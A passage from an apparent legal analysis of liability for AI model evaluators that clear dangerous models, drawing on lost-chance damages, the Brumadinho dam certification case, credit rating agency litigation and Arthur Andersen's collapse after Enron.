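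English courts are more willing to compensate for a lost chance when the loss is financial than when it is a physical injury. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a claimant whose financial loss depended on what a third party would have done can recover in proportion to the chance, if the chance was substantial. But in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused, by three votes to two, to compensate a man whose doctor had carelessly delayed his cancer treatment, which cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42 percent to 25 percent. The injured patients in the hypothetical case would therefore probably get nothing for a 12 percent chance, while a business with a purely financial claim might get something if it first established a duty.

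Many American states allow lost-chance claims, mainly in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award for a patient's lost 37.5 percent chance of survival, but limited its decision to medical malpractice. A California appeals court rejected such claims even for patients in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). An American court would have to extend the law considerably to reach the $60 million figure.

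German law generally rejects lost-chance damages, but a doctor who commits a gross error may have to prove that the error did not cause the injury. In 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof applied similar reasoning to lifeguards who had failed to notice a drowning child. Victims of a misused model could argue that an evaluator hired to protect life should bear the same burden of proof, although an evaluator is much further from the injury than a lifeguard.

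Victims of the same attack in different countries may therefore get different legal results. Winau and colleagues note that EU rules generally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred to tort claims. A choice-of-law clause in the certifier's contract with its client cannot change this for victims, because they are not parties to it.

### The dam at Brumadinho

A German court is now applying Brazilian law for this reason, in a case about whether refusing to certify a dam would have saved lives. The dam, owned by the mining company Vale, held waste from an iron ore mine at Brumadinho in Brazil. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 272 people, including two unborn children. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a separate group from TÜV Rheinland, had certified it as stable four months earlier.

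#### What the engineers knew

The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet, loosely packed waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. Engineers measure the margin against collapse with a safety factor, which is the strength holding a slope up divided by the force pulling it down. A slope fails when the factor falls to 1. According to evidence from the Brazilian investigations, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of about 1.09 for liquefaction, although experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of TÜV SÜD's engineers warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably miss 1.3. The engineer wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, and that not signing would stop work at the mine immediately.

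They signed, and investigators later concluded that the Brazilian firm had lowered its standards so that the dam would reach the required factor, according to the *Factsheet* (2026) of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a campaign group that supports the victims. Internal emails suggest that the firm's staff feared losing Vale's business. TÜV SÜD denies liability and maintains that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, according to Knauth's *Unfall* (2026).

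#### Whether a refusal would have saved lives

If the investigators are right, the engineers had already found the danger, so it doesn't matter whether a careful test would have found it. The dispute is about what would have happened after a refusal to certify. The claimants say that the authorities would have evacuated communities and that people would not have gone into the mine. Their lawyers, in Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), add that the mine needed the certificates to keep operating. ECCHR's *Q&A* partly supports the claimants, since it says that Brazilian authorities usually intervene only when a certifier reports a problem. The engineer's email is probably better evidence, because it predicted the effect of a refusal before there was any lawsuit.

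However, Vale might have found yet another firm willing to certify the dam. ECCHR reports that several other firms had already refused because of safety defects, and Vale had kept looking. A court should be reluctant to accept this excuse, because every careless certifier could point to a less scrupulous competitor. AI developers could shop around in the same way, though the EU's AI Act makes this harder by requiring notified bodies to tell one another when they refuse an approval.

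Engineers also disagree about what set off the collapse. A panel that Vale's lawyers hired blamed slow movement inside the dam and heavy rain, while a later study for Brazilian prosecutors found that drilling on the day could have triggered it. The trigger doesn't matter much to the claim, because if a refusal would have emptied the buildings below the dam, it would have saved the people inside them whatever caused the collapse.

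#### The proceedings in Germany and Brazil

About 1,500 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD in the Munich Regional Court. Parents, children and partners of the dead each want around €680,000, according to Pogust Goodhead. In May 2026 the court spent much of a three-day hearing on an expert's account of Brazilian liability law. It resumed on 2 December to hear the first of three engineers, with further hearings set for 3 and 10 December.

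The claimants are suing the German parent company, so they also have to connect that company to its Brazilian subsidiary's work. Knauth reports that the first witness, a Brazilian engineer, said colleagues had regarded a German engineer as something like a superior. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff presented their doubts to that engineer, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. The technical reports the court ordered had not arrived by late November, according to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable.

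Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not brought charges. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that the time to bring charges will run out in January 2029.

The criminal hearings in Brazil began on 23 February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027, according to the federal court TRF6 (2026). The defendants are 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and two companies, Vale and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian company. The main charge against the individuals is intentional homicide, on the theory that they foresaw the risk of death and accepted it. In April, the Superior Court of Justice restored the case against one of them, Vale's former president, according to the federal prosecutors' bulletin MPF (2026). *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported that three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale then asked the same court to end the prosecution.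 The court refused in June, according to Correio da Manhã (2026).

A criminal court may well demand more than a civil one. A separate case concerns the Mariana dam, which collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. An appeal court has upheld the acquittals of the consultancy VOGBR and its senior engineer, who had vouched for the dam's stability. Correio da Manhã (2026) reported in September that prosecutors were considering a further appeal.

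Victims of a misused AI model would have to win on two issues that do not arise in the Munich case over the Brumadinho dam, because no outside wrongdoer attacked the dam. The first is what the criminal would have done if the evaluator had not cleared the model. The second is whether a stranger's crime should excuse the evaluator.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so that the criminal alone is responsible. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, because it had no reason to expect a fire.

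The result changes when the duty was meant to guard against the crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator was liable for the loss because theft was what locking the door should have prevented. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which adopts the same principle, a third person's act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime, when the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant careless.

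In 2003 an American federal judge applied this reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001, refusing to dismiss claims against airlines and airport security companies. Screeners search passengers to stop people from hijacking aircraft, so the hijackers' crimes did not automatically excuse careless screening. The ruling came before trial, and nearly all the claims later settled, so no jury tested the theory.

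The evaluator in the hypothetical case resembles the screeners if it agreed to test for cyberattacks and didn't. It would have a much better defense if the criminal had used the model for a kind of fraud that nobody had asked the evaluator to consider.

### When the criminal alters the weights

The evaluator could also argue that the criminal used a different model from the one it cleared. *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999) gives this argument some support. The owner of the World Trade Center sued the makers of fertiliser that terrorists had used in the 1993 bombing, arguing that the makers should have sold a less explosive formula. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the fertiliser became a bomb only after the terrorists combined it with other ingredients.

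That reasoning works less well for an evaluator, because the evaluator sold a judgement about misuse, whereas the manufacturers sold fertiliser for growing crops. A careful evaluator of an open-weight model has to allow for retraining, so the criminal's alteration should excuse the evaluator only if the alteration created most of the danger.

A criminal who strips out a model's refusals uncovers an ability the model already had, while one who trains it on a large stolen collection of attack code may give it an ability that no careful evaluator would have found. Many real cases will fall between these. The parties' experts could measure how much ability the criminal added by comparing the criminal's copy with the original model after removing only the original's refusals. If the two perform equally well on the relevant tasks, the published weights already had the dangerous ability.

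The experts should also apply the criminal's training to another open model that was available at the time. If that model becomes just as dangerous, the criminal could have used it instead, and the victims would have trouble proving that the clearance was a factual cause of the harm, even if the alteration did not break the chain of causation.

### Dividing the bill

If the victims prove causation, several defendants may be liable for the same $500 million. A court must then decide how much blame each bears, and who pays when one of them, usually the criminal, has no money.

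Juries sometimes put more of the blame on a negligent party than on the criminal. In 2005 a New York jury assigned 68 percent of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, for poor security in the garage, and 32 percent to the terrorists. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity.

Juries have less experience of dividing fault over AI. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that makers of automated vehicles had avoided liability in most American cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. The driver was careless rather than criminal, but the verdict shows that a jury may hold a company partly responsible for its system even when a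 person misused it.

Suppose a jury in the hypothetical case assigns 70 percent of the fault to the criminal, 25 percent to the developer and 5 percent to the evaluator. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the evaluator owes $25 million. Some courts refuse to assign a share to a deliberate criminal, because a careless guard would otherwise pay less the worse the crime was. If the developer and evaluator still split the fault 5 to 1, the evaluator then owes a sixth of the total, or about $83 million.

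In California, the division could matter much less. Defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, so victims can collect the full amount of those losses from any liable defendant. For pain and other non-economic harm, each defendant pays only its own share. If $400 million of the loss is economic and the developer is bankrupt, the evaluator could owe $405 million despite bearing only 5 percent of the fault. It could seek reimbursement from the others, but it would recover little from a bankrupt company and a criminal with no money. English, French and German law also generally let victims recover all of a shared loss from one defendant.

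Lost-chance damages would reduce this exposure, because the evaluator's liability would start at $60 million instead of $500 million. A court that also limited the evaluator to its own 5 percent share would award $3 million. A court could consistently apply both reductions, because the 12 percent reflects doubt about whether care would have prevented the attack, and the 5 percent reflects the evaluator's share of the blame if it would have.

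## Test the evaluator's defences: the experience of credit rating agencies

An evaluator that might owe from $3 million to $405 million will look for a defence that ends the case before a jury divides the blame. Credit rating agencies, private firms that grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, have already tried the most obvious defences. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors sued them for giving top ratings to securities that later failed. The agencies replied that a rating was an opinion protected as free speech, that they had told investors not to rely on it, and that they had no contract with investors. A federal rule also exempted them from the liability that auditors face when a company sells securities to the public.

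### How the ratings failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and hired agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's to rate them. The bank chose the agency and paid it, so a strict agency could lose the work. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

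The agencies also rated structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which borrowed money for short periods, bought longer-term assets such as mortgage securities, and earned the difference in interest. The California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees’ Retirement System v. Moody’s Investors Service, Inc* (2014) describes this business, mostly from the complaint of CalPERS, the state's pension fund. An agency earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating a typical SIV, compared with about $50,000 for an ordinary municipal bond of the same size. It often received its fee only if the SIV's notes went on sale, which in practice required a high rating. Agents for CalPERS invested about $1.3 billion in three SIVs with top ratings. None of the 28 SIVs ever created survived, and these three collapsed in 2007 and 2008. CalPERS said it lost hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps more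 than $1 billion.

CalPERS's expert, a former Moody's analyst, identified a basic flaw in the ratings. The agencies had foreseen that an SIV might be unable to borrow again, but they assumed it could then sell its assets to repay investors. The panic that stopped the lending also made the assets very hard to sell. An AI evaluator would make a similar mistake if it assumed that a developer's monitoring would catch whatever the model's refusals missed, when a single kind of attack could defeat both.

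Investors rarely recovered their losses from the agencies. To prove fraud, they had to show that the agency did not believe its own rating, and claims of carelessness were often dismissed at the outset. In 2012, for example, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by five Ohio pension funds over losses of about $457 million. It held that the ratings were predictions and that the agencies owed no duty to such a broad class of buyers.

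### Free speech and opinion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution often protects false statements on matters of public concern unless the speaker acted with "actual malice", meaning it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court developed this rule for libel suits against newspapers. If it also covers ratings, an investor can't win by proving an agency was careless.

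Some courts have accepted this defence. In 2005 a federal judge in Texas applied the rule to ratings of Enron, the energy company that had collapsed in 2001, because the agencies had published the ratings nationally and the finances of such a large company concerned the public. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the software company Compuware over its own rating, reasoning that the rating was a prediction and did not imply any fact that could be proved false.

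*Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* had the opposite result. Investors in a structured investment vehicle called Cheyne sued the agencies and Morgan Stanley, which had sold the notes. In September 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to dismiss their fraud claim. According to Claims Journal (2009), she held that agencies do not receive the broadest free-speech protection when they distribute a rating only to a limited group of investors. She also held that investors can challenge an opinion if the speaker "does not genuinely and reasonably believe it" or has no factual basis for it. According to PLANSPONSOR, she noted that the agencies' fees were more than three times the normal rate and depended on their giving the desired ratings.

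That victory was narrow. Fraud was the only claim against the agencies to survive the 2009 rulings, according to InsureReinsure. Davis Polk, which defended Morgan Stanley, reports that in June 2010 the judge refused to let the investors sue as a class, so each had to bring its own case. Fourteen did, and according to their lawyers, Robbins Geller, they settled two weeks before trial in April 2013, so no jury decided whether the ratings were fraudulent.

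In the CalPERS case, the agencies asked the court to dismiss the claim early under a California law against suits that punish people for speaking out. The California Court of Appeal refused. It found the distinction between public and private ratings persuasive, but did not decide the free-speech defence because the agencies had also posted the SIV ratings online. It more firmly rejected the argument that a rating is only a prediction. The agencies had seen confidential information, set requirements for the SIVs' design, and charged to keep the ratings up to date, so a jury could find that a rating described the SIV's financial health at the time. The ruling established only that CalPERS had enough evidence to continue.

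An Australian court held a full trial in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012). Thirteen local councils in New South Wales had bought complex notes that the bank ABN Amro created and S&P rated AAA. According to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*, the councils bought them between November 2006 and June 2007, and the notes then fell below 10 percent of their purchase price. Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012) put the councils' losses at an estimated A$30 million. Justice Jayne Jagot found that S&P had adopted the bank's own model and a figure for market volatility that was about half the true one. She held S&P liable, along with the bank and the firm that had sold the notes to the councils.

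The appeal court unanimously upheld the ruling against S&P in 2014. The AAA rating meant that S&P thought the notes' ability to pay was "extremely strong". Mondaq's *Full Federal Court Upholds Landmark Judgment* explains that S&P had also implied it had reached that opinion carefully and on reasonable grounds, which it had not. The Federal Court of Australia's *Appendix 7* describes the trial ruling as probably the first anywhere to hold a rating agency liable for negligence and misleading conduct.

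The US Supreme Court has since taken a somewhat similar view of opinions in the documents companies file before selling securities. In *Omnicare* (2015), it held that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about how it reached the opinion. An evaluator that relied entirely on the developer's own test results could mislead readers in the same way if it wrote "we believe the model is safe" without disclosing the source of those results.

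### Telling people not to rely on the rating

Rating agencies tell readers that a rating is not a recommendation to buy, sell or hold a security. Moody's subscription website went further, warning users not to rely on any rating when making an investment decision. The agencies argued that CalPERS, the largest state pension fund in the United States, had no excuse for ignoring these warnings.

The California Court of Appeal was not persuaded by the agencies' disclaimers, which did not reveal CalPERS's complaint that the agencies had no reasonable basis for the ratings. Under California law, a disclaimer would bar the claim only if relying on the rating was "preposterous and irrational". CalPERS could hardly have checked the ratings itself, because the SIVs kept their assets secret even from many people inside the agencies. Moody's chief executive had told Congress that investors in such products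 lacked the data to do their own analysis. S&P's disclaimers did not protect it from liability in Australia either.

A disclaimer did protect the defendant in the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). A bank gave a favourable reference for a customer but stated that it did so "without responsibility", and an advertising agency that relied on the reference lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that a careless reference could make a bank liable, but held that the disclaimer had prevented this bank from taking on any duty. The bank had given the reference free of charge, while the rating agencies had charged large fees for ratings that they knew issuers would use to sell notes.

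All these disclaimers addressed people who had read something and lost money. The patients in the hypothetical case never read the evaluator's report, so a sentence telling them not to rely on it cannot show that they acted unreasonably. Under English law, a business also cannot use a notice to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A disclaimer is more likely to help against the patients' claims if it accurately states the limits of the evaluator's work.

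### No contract with the investors

As in *Ultramares*, the lack of a contract helps an agency most when the class of possible readers is large and vague. The California Court of Appeal thought CalPERS belonged to a small enough class because only wealthy or institutional investors could legally buy SIV notes, and S&P's former director testified that those investors were the rating's audience. That class could still contain thousands of investors. The Australian courts based the duty on S&P's knowledge that potential investors would rely on its opinion, according to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*.

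In *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, the law firm CMS thinks it would be much harder to establish that a rating agency owed a duty to sophisticated investors, or over products simple enough for investors to assess. By the same reasoning, a large technology company that built a product on a cleared model would have a weaker claim against the evaluator than a clinic that bought the product.

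S&P and its parent paid CalPERS $125 million in February 2015, and California was to pass on another $176 million from a government settlement, according to Orrick's *California Public Employees’ Retirement System Settles with Credit Rating Agency* (2015). Moody's settled with CalPERS for $130 million the following year. But few investors could afford to litigate for nearly six years, as CalPERS had done before S&P settled.

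### What the government obtained

The US government accused S&P of fraud, so it did not have to establish that the agency owed investors a duty of care. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*. S&P admitted that it had promised investors independent ratings while letting its relationships with issuers influence when it updated its rating model. It also admitted that it had continued to issue and confirm positive ratings even though relevant staff knew in 2007 that many home loans were in arrears and losses were probable.

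Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay nearly $864 million, including a federal penalty of $437.5 million, with the rest going to 21 states and the District of Columbia. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*, the agency acknowledged that from 2004 it had rated some triple-A securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, without telling the general market. It also acknowledged that it had left managers to resolve the "dilemma" between the quality of ratings and the need to win business, and that in October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first check suggested some mortgage ratings were "4 notches off".

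Neither agency admitted breaking the law. S&P's parent, McGraw Hill Financial (2015), said its settlement contained no findings of violations, and Moody's (2017) said its settlement contained no admission of liability. An investor could use the admitted facts as evidence, but would still have to prove its own claim.

The most relevant of these facts for an AI evaluator is that Moody's departed from its published method. An evaluator that relaxes its published method for an important client without saying so can face a claim of deception, even if it owes no duty of care to anyone outside the contract. The free-speech defence is also least useful in such a case, because it doesn't protect a speaker that knows its statement is false.

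### The exemption that Congress repealed

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes certain experts, such as auditors, liable to buyers of newly issued securities. Before a public sale, the issuer files a registration statement, and an expert whose work appears in it must consent. If that work contains a material misstatement, the expert is liable unless it proves that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it wrote. Buyers usually don't have to prove that they relied on the expert. This rule would have helped investors much more than ordinary negligence law, but in 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 436(g), which exempted the ratings of officially recognised agencies. Investors tried to avoid the exemption by arguing that the agencies were underwriters because they had helped design the securities. A federal appeals court in New York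 rejected that argument in 2011.

By then Congress had repealed the exemption through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis. The repeal took effect on 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, announced that they would not consent to the use of their ratings in registration statements.

The refusal stopped public sales of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as car loans or mortgages. SEC rules required the issuer to disclose any rating on which a sale depended, but the issuer could not include the rating without the agency's consent. Ford's finance company withdrew a sale that Wednesday, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Gives Six-Month Reprieve To Rating Agencies*. An industry group said markets would have been "flash frozen".

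On the Thursday, the SEC's staff gave way and told Ford in a letter that, for the next six months, they would not recommend action against issuers of asset-backed securities that omitted the ratings. Ford then went ahead with its $1.08 billion sale, as Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* records. Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act’s Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) explains that further staff guidance let companies continue to issue ordinary corporate bonds much as before.

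Congress made the agencies liable if their ratings appeared in registration statements, and the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. On 23 November 2010 the SEC's staff extended this relief "pending further notice", because the agencies still refused to have their ratings included and registered sales could not otherwise continue. The SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) argues that registration itself benefits investors, who might lose that protection if issuers turned to private sales.

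The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected in 2011 that the relief was inconsistent with Congress's intent, and called a duty of competence for rating agencies "a good thing". Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw the relief. According to the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, consumer groups petitioned for its repeal again in January 2023. It is unclear whether the relief still stands.

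#### Would AI evaluators withdraw too?

This episode shows that a few firms whose approval a market needs can defeat a new liability rule within days by refusing to cooperate. An evaluator's lobbyist could also cite it as proof that liability drives gatekeepers away.

But the agencies never stopped rating securities. They refused to let issuers quote the ratings in one kind of document, and they lost little by refusing because investors could still find the ratings elsewhere. Nobody learned what fee would have persuaded the agencies to consent, because the SEC gave way after a day. If it had held firm, issuers might have paid more or sold privately, or a smaller agency might have accepted the risk to win business. Congress had also made consenting unusually unattractive by imposing the liability almost overnight, with no cap and no time to buy insurance.

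The closest parallel in AI would be an evaluator that continued to test models for developers but refused to sign the formal clearance. If the law required a clearance, developers would press the regulator for a waiver, as Ford did. The regulator might find this easier to refuse than Ford's request, because delaying a model mostly hurts its developer, while a frozen credit market quickly hurts borrowers. It might find it harder if officials feared that domestic developers would fall behind foreign ones. Legislators should settle the evaluator's liability well before clearance becomes compulsory, and decide by then who will clear models if evaluators refuse.

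### Europe's rule for gross negligence

The European Union chose a rule between immunity and liability for ordinary negligence. Since 2013, Article 35a of its regulation on credit rating agencies has let investors and issuers claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affects a rating. The rules cover matters such as conflicts of interest, rating methods and disclosure, so an agency isn't liable under the article merely because a rating turns out to be wrong.

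An investor must also show that it relied on the rating reasonably and with due care, and must give the court accurate and detailed information about the breach, which is difficult for an outsider who has never seen the agency's files. National law defines gross negligence. An agency can limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law permits it. The article does not rule out other claims under national law.

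CMS wondered in 2014 how many claims investors would bring under the new rule, if any. No award of damages under Article 35a is well known, although some claims may have been settled privately. The demanding standard of proof is probably one reason. Another may be that rated debt in Europe has not collapsed since 2013 on the scale it did in 2008, so the lack of well-known awards is weak evidence of how the article would work in a crisis.

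If legislators copied Article 35a for AI, most victims would have no claim under it. The patients in the hypothetical case, for example, are neither investors nor issuers. Even if legislators extended the right to them, the patients would have to show that leaving out the test was grossly negligent, and the evaluator may only have been careless. The rule would still be more generous to victims than the FRONTIER Act's exception for willful misconduct, because gross negligence does not require an intention to do wrong.

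### Applying the defences to AI

The agencies' defences would protect some AI evaluators much better than others. The table compares three kinds of work in an American court.

| Defence | Research report | Pass or fail certificate | Clearance required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected opinion | Strong if published for general debate and honest | Weaker, especially if sold for a particular customer's use | Probably weak, but largely untested |
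| Warning not to rely on it | Strong against readers who lose money | Weak if the evaluator knows customers need the certificate | Very weak, because the law itself relies on it |
| No contract | Strong against investors | Depends on how narrow the intended audience is | Depends on whom the law is meant to protect |
| Exemption by statute | None specific to AI | None in SB 813 | Only if legislators grant one, as the FRONTIER Act would for its IVOs |

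A research report has the best claim to constitutional protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of a reference book. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty would discourage publishers from spreading ideas. An evaluator that publishes its findings for other researchers can make a similar argument, although it is more like the book's author than its publisher.

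A pass or fail certificate is harder to describe as a contribution to debate, because the evaluator sells it to one client, knowing that the client will show it to customers. Many certificates also make factual claims that a court can check, such as that the evaluator ran a particular set of tests and the model scored below a stated threshold. Calling the remaining risk "acceptable" is closer to giving an opinion, but under the reasoning in the Australian case it would still imply that the evaluator had reasonable grounds.

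Posting the certificate on a public website might strengthen the evaluator's free-speech defence, since American courts have protected published ratings more than private ones. That would be an odd reason to excuse the evaluator, because wider publication also exposes more people to the evaluator's mistakes.

### When the law requires the judgement

An evaluator could argue that its judgement is still an opinion when a statute requires it. The rating agencies' history partly supports this argument. Langenbucher notes that several laws before 2008 relied on ratings, and cites the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, who argued that this had turned ratings into a "regulatory licence". Issuers were partly paying for access to buyers who could not otherwise purchase their debt. Yet courts in cases such as Compuware's treated ratings as protected opinions, and focused more on who received a rating than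 on the legal privileges it brought.

The defence should nevertheless fail for most clearances required by law. Such a clearance gives the developer legal permission to release the model, whether or not it persuades any reader. A doctor who carelessly misreads a scan also expresses an opinion, but the patient can still sue for malpractice. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court cited malpractice law as an example of a long-standing rule that regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally.

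The victims also need not prove that the clearance was false. Under section 324A of the Restatement, they could claim that the evaluator carried out a protective service carelessly by leaving out a test. The evaluator would answer that the omission could not hurt anyone until it reported the result, so the claim is really about speech. This argument is unattractive because a court that accepted it would also have to excuse a building inspector who never visited the building.

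The wording of the legal requirement could still matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Careful experts could disagree about that, so a court should be slow to call either answer negligent. If a statute instead required the evaluator to certify that it had run specified tests, including tests on retrained copies of an open-weight model, the evaluator would find it hard to call its certificate an opinion. The evaluator in the hypothetical case could not truthfully have signed such a certificate.

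## Estimate what the threat of liability does to evaluators: Arthur Andersen after Enron

An evaluator whose legal defences fail may have to pay damages, and legislators need to estimate how that risk would change its behaviour. It might test more thoroughly, charge more, turn away risky clients or stop evaluating. AI evaluators have no record of lawsuits, so most of the evidence comes from auditors of company accounts. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, which collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron went bankrupt. Investors' lawsuits had little to do with the collapse, although people often cite it as proof that liability can destroy a gatekeeper.

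### What Andersen approved and what it shredded

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the possibility that its fees would reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

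Enron hid debts and losses in special-purpose entities, companies set up for a single transaction. It could leave such an entity out of its accounts only if outside investors had put in at least 3 percent of the capital and bore a real risk of losing it. Some entities, including one called Chewco, failed that test. Andersen said Enron had withheld documents about Chewco. Other mistakes are harder to blame on Enron. Andersen let it add about $1 billion to its stated net worth by counting promises to pay for Enron's own shares, which accounting rules did not allow. An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and some related partnerships, so it was auditing deals it had helped to arrange. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

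In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

The shredding began in October, as Enron prepared to announce large losses. An Andersen lawyer suggested reminding the team auditing Enron of the firm's document policy, which required staff to discard drafts and other papers not needed for the final audit file. On 23 October the lead partner, David Duncan, told the team to follow the policy, and staff destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic files. Andersen already knew that the SEC had begun questioning Enron. The team stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a demand for its documents.

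### The prosecution and the investors' claims

In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen itself with obstructing an official proceeding by persuading its staff to destroy documents, not with doing a bad audit. A jury convicted the firm in June, and the judge later fined it $500,000. The conviction mattered much more than the fine, because SEC rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies. Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. Its workforce fell from more than 80,000 to a few hundred, according to getAbstract.

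Some large clients left after Andersen admitted the shredding in January, before the indictment. The indictment made staying much riskier for the others, because a company whose auditor loses the right to practise has nobody to sign its accounts.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, and had not required jurors to link the shredding to a particular proceeding that Andersen foresaw. The justices did not say Andersen was innocent, but prosecutors never retried it. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, notes that the ruling came far too late to revive the firm.

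Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, nearly all of it from banks that had done business with Enron. The Andersen firms paid roughly $100 million. Shortly before the indictment, Andersen had reportedly offered about $750 million, so the prosecution may have cost the investors several hundred million dollars. The civil claims might have bankrupted Andersen even without the prosecution, because investors had lost tens of billions of dollars and its partners could have paid only a small part of that.

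Other large accounting firms have survived big civil claims. Coffee (2019) reports in *Why Do Auditors Fail?* that a federal court ordered PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in 2018 to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. PwC settled for $335 million the following year and stayed in business. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff could not pay either sum, so civil liability could destroy it even without a criminal prosecution.

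### Why an auditor was supposed to refuse

Before Enron, many lawyers and economists thought that an auditor would stay honest to protect its reputation, because it had too many other clients to lose. In 1990 federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook rejected a fraud claim against the accountants Ernst & Whinney, partly because he thought it would have been "irrational" for them to join in a client's fraud.

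A simple model shows what this theory depends on. Suppose a client provides a share *s* of an evaluator's revenue and will leave if the evaluator refuses to approve its work. If the evaluator gives in, outsiders will find out and ruin it with probability *p*. The evaluator keeps 1 − *s* of its revenue if it refuses and 1 − *p* on average if it gives in, so giving in pays only if *p* is smaller than *s*.

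Andersen had worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001, and Enron's fees were roughly 0.6 percent of that. For the firm as a whole, giving in made sense only if the chance of ruin was below 0.6 percent. But Enron was nearly all of Duncan's work. A partner whose career depends on one client has an *s* close to 1, and may take a risk that would be absurd for the firm.

An AI evaluator with four equally large clients has an *s* of 25 percent, so it could profit from indulging one of them even if the chance of ruin were one in five. The other conditions for the theory are not much more favourable:

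| Condition | Andersen at Enron | A new specialist AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No single client matters much | True of the firm, but not of the partners in charge | Usually false, because few companies develop the most capable models |
| The evaluator has a valuable reputation | Yes, despite earlier scandals | Not at first |
| Outsiders discover bad work | Only once the client was failing | Doubtful, because few people can trace an attack to a missing test |
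| The client wants a strict examination | Enron's managers did not | Some developers do, if customers or insurers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one |

Langenbucher concludes that start-up evaluators, with no reputation to lose, may find it rational to win business by giving overly positive certificates. The accountancy firms entering the market do have reputations, but many also sell consulting to the companies they would examine. Coffee thinks auditors have used cheap audits to attract clients for their more profitable consulting, which gives them a reason to accommodate those clients.

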